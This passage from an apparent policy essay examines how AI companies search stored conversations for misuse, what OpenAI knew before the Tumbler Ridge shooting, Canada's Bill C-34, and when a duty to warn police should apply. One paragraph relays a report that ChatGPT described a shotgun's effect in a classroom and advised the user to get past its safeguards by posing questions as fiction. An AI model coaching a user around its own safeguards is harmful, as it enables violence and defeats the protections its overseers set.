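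OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, which led to a new dispute. In a motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that OpenAI removed so much from the 20 million logs that they became unusable. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and falsely told the court that it could not search a large set of logs for specific content. These are one side's accusations, and much of the testimony behind them is redacted in the filing.

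The dispute still points to a legal risk for companies that search stored conversations for misuse. A company that publishes reports about tracing a tweet to its prompt will find it difficult to persuade a judge that it can't search its logs, even though searching years of everyone's compressed chats is much harder than searching the recent activity of suspicious accounts. Its stored conversations also become more useful to litigants and police as its investigators get better at searching them.

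### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to DW, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home before shooting five children and a teacher at a secondary school.

The best source for what OpenAI knew is a letter that its vice president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026) writes that an automated system detected Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account and that people then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. It did not contact the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

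The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the account had drawn attention for troubling posts. An existing rule caught the account and a person looked at it, so this was not a hunt. If there was a failure, it was in the decision that followed. OpenAI has not published the conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether that decision was reasonable given what the reviewers saw.

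O'Leary also reports that OpenAI found a second account belonging to Van Rootselaar only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. The company already had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it had missed her. A search that started from the first account's indicators might have found the second one months earlier, though O'Leary does not explain how the two were connected or when the second one opened.

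OpenAI had also loosened its criteria for going to the police. They now cover a user who poses a risk without naming a target, a weapon and a time. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. She dates the work on them to "several months ago" but does not say when they took effect. If they took effect before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned under the old criteria, just as network defenders search old logs after learning of a new flaw. OpenAI might then have reported this account to the police in time.

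In September the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were details of the conversations. According to the summary in The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If the report is accurate, the log contained evidence of a fault in the model as well as of a dangerous user. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

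### The Canadian bill and rules elsewhere

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. According to the government's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, if a user expressed an intention to hurt someone, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to immediate human support. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) of content suggesting that a person will kill or seriously harm someone else.

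The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would not require services to search proactively for harmful content. It also covers only some AI systems. Under the bill, a chatbot service must be open to the public and able to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. ChatGPT would presumably qualify, but a coding agent that a business uses through an API might not.

Critics disagree about whether Bill C-34 goes too far or not far enough. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted by the Canadian Press, thinks existing offences and the bill's new duties would be enough. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects to a clause that would make companies disclose any criteria they have for passing chats to the RCMP. It predicts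 that companies would take this as encouragement to report too much, giving police private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. The clause seems to let companies have no criteria, so the Commission's guidelines will matter more.

The bill was not yet law in early December. Geist's *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) describes a packed hearing before the House of Commons heritage committee and criticises how much the bill leaves to later regulations. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) quotes the minister responsible, Marc Miller, citing Tumbler Ridge to defend the bill.

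Canadian politicians were asking for more disclosure in the same year that Canadian regulators faulted OpenAI over privacy. The company must send the regulators quarterly updates until it has met its commitments (Bronskill and Karadeglija, 2026, *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*).

Other places had relevant rules before the shooting. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life, including one that is likely to happen. This rule comes closest to a duty to warn, but lawyers can dispute whether a chatbot is a hosting service. Under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI would have had to report a death only after it happened. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires a report within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent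 risk of death. Such incidents involve catastrophes, stolen models or loss of control, so one person's plan to attack a school would not count.

### When a finding should lead to a warning

Canadian privacy law let OpenAI disclose personal information in an emergency that threatened someone's life, but did not require it to. US law was similar. OpenAI's old standard of "credible and imminent planning" looks much like the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and the resemblance may not be a coincidence. A company that reports on weaker grounds helps the police but takes a greater legal risk. The exception also refers to US government bodies, so a direct report to the RCMP fits its wording poorly. A company might have to go through the FBI or rely on the user's consent.

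The best-known duty to warn in the US comes from a 1976 California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. The court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. OpenAI's reviewers were not treating Van Rootselaar and apparently knew of no specific victim. But they did know of the danger signs that led to the ban, and they may have been the only people in a position to see them. Courts may yet decide whether that is enough to create a similar duty, as families from Tumbler Ridge were planning by May to seek US$1 billion from OpenAI.

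With a looser standard for reporting users to the police, a company reports more future attackers but also more harmless people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 10,000 users a year for violent content and that ten of them later attack someone. Under a rule that requires a target, a weapon and a time, it reports 50 users, including two of the ten. Under a looser rule, it reports 1,000, including seven. The police learn of five more future attackers and 945 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 189 for each additional attacker. That may be acceptable if the police respond by checking a firearms register, but it is much harder to accept if they send armed officers to a teenager who was writing a horror story.

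The case for a duty to warn is stronger when the company knows who is in danger and the harm has already begun. If an attacker is copying a business's database, the company can warn the business without revealing the attacker's conversations to the police, and few victims would object. Anthropic says that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to Anthropic. A legal duty to warn identified victims of break-ins would intrude little on privacy, yet the Canadian bill concentrates on death and serious injury. In the biology cases, however, Anthropic could identify neither a victim nor an intention to harm, so a duty to warn would be hard to apply, although a government might still want to know about the research.

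A duty that applies only when a company knows of a danger gives the company a reason not to look. A provider that searches stored conversations will find more dangerous users than one that deletes everything, and will face more blame when it misjudges a user. Lawmakers could require searches, but this would raise the privacy objection again. In the US it could also endanger prosecutions, because a company that searches on the government's orders may count as the government's agent, and its searches would then be subject to constitutional limits. A narrower remedy would protect companies from liability for honest mistakes if they follow a published standard, record each decision, and review old cases when the standard changes.
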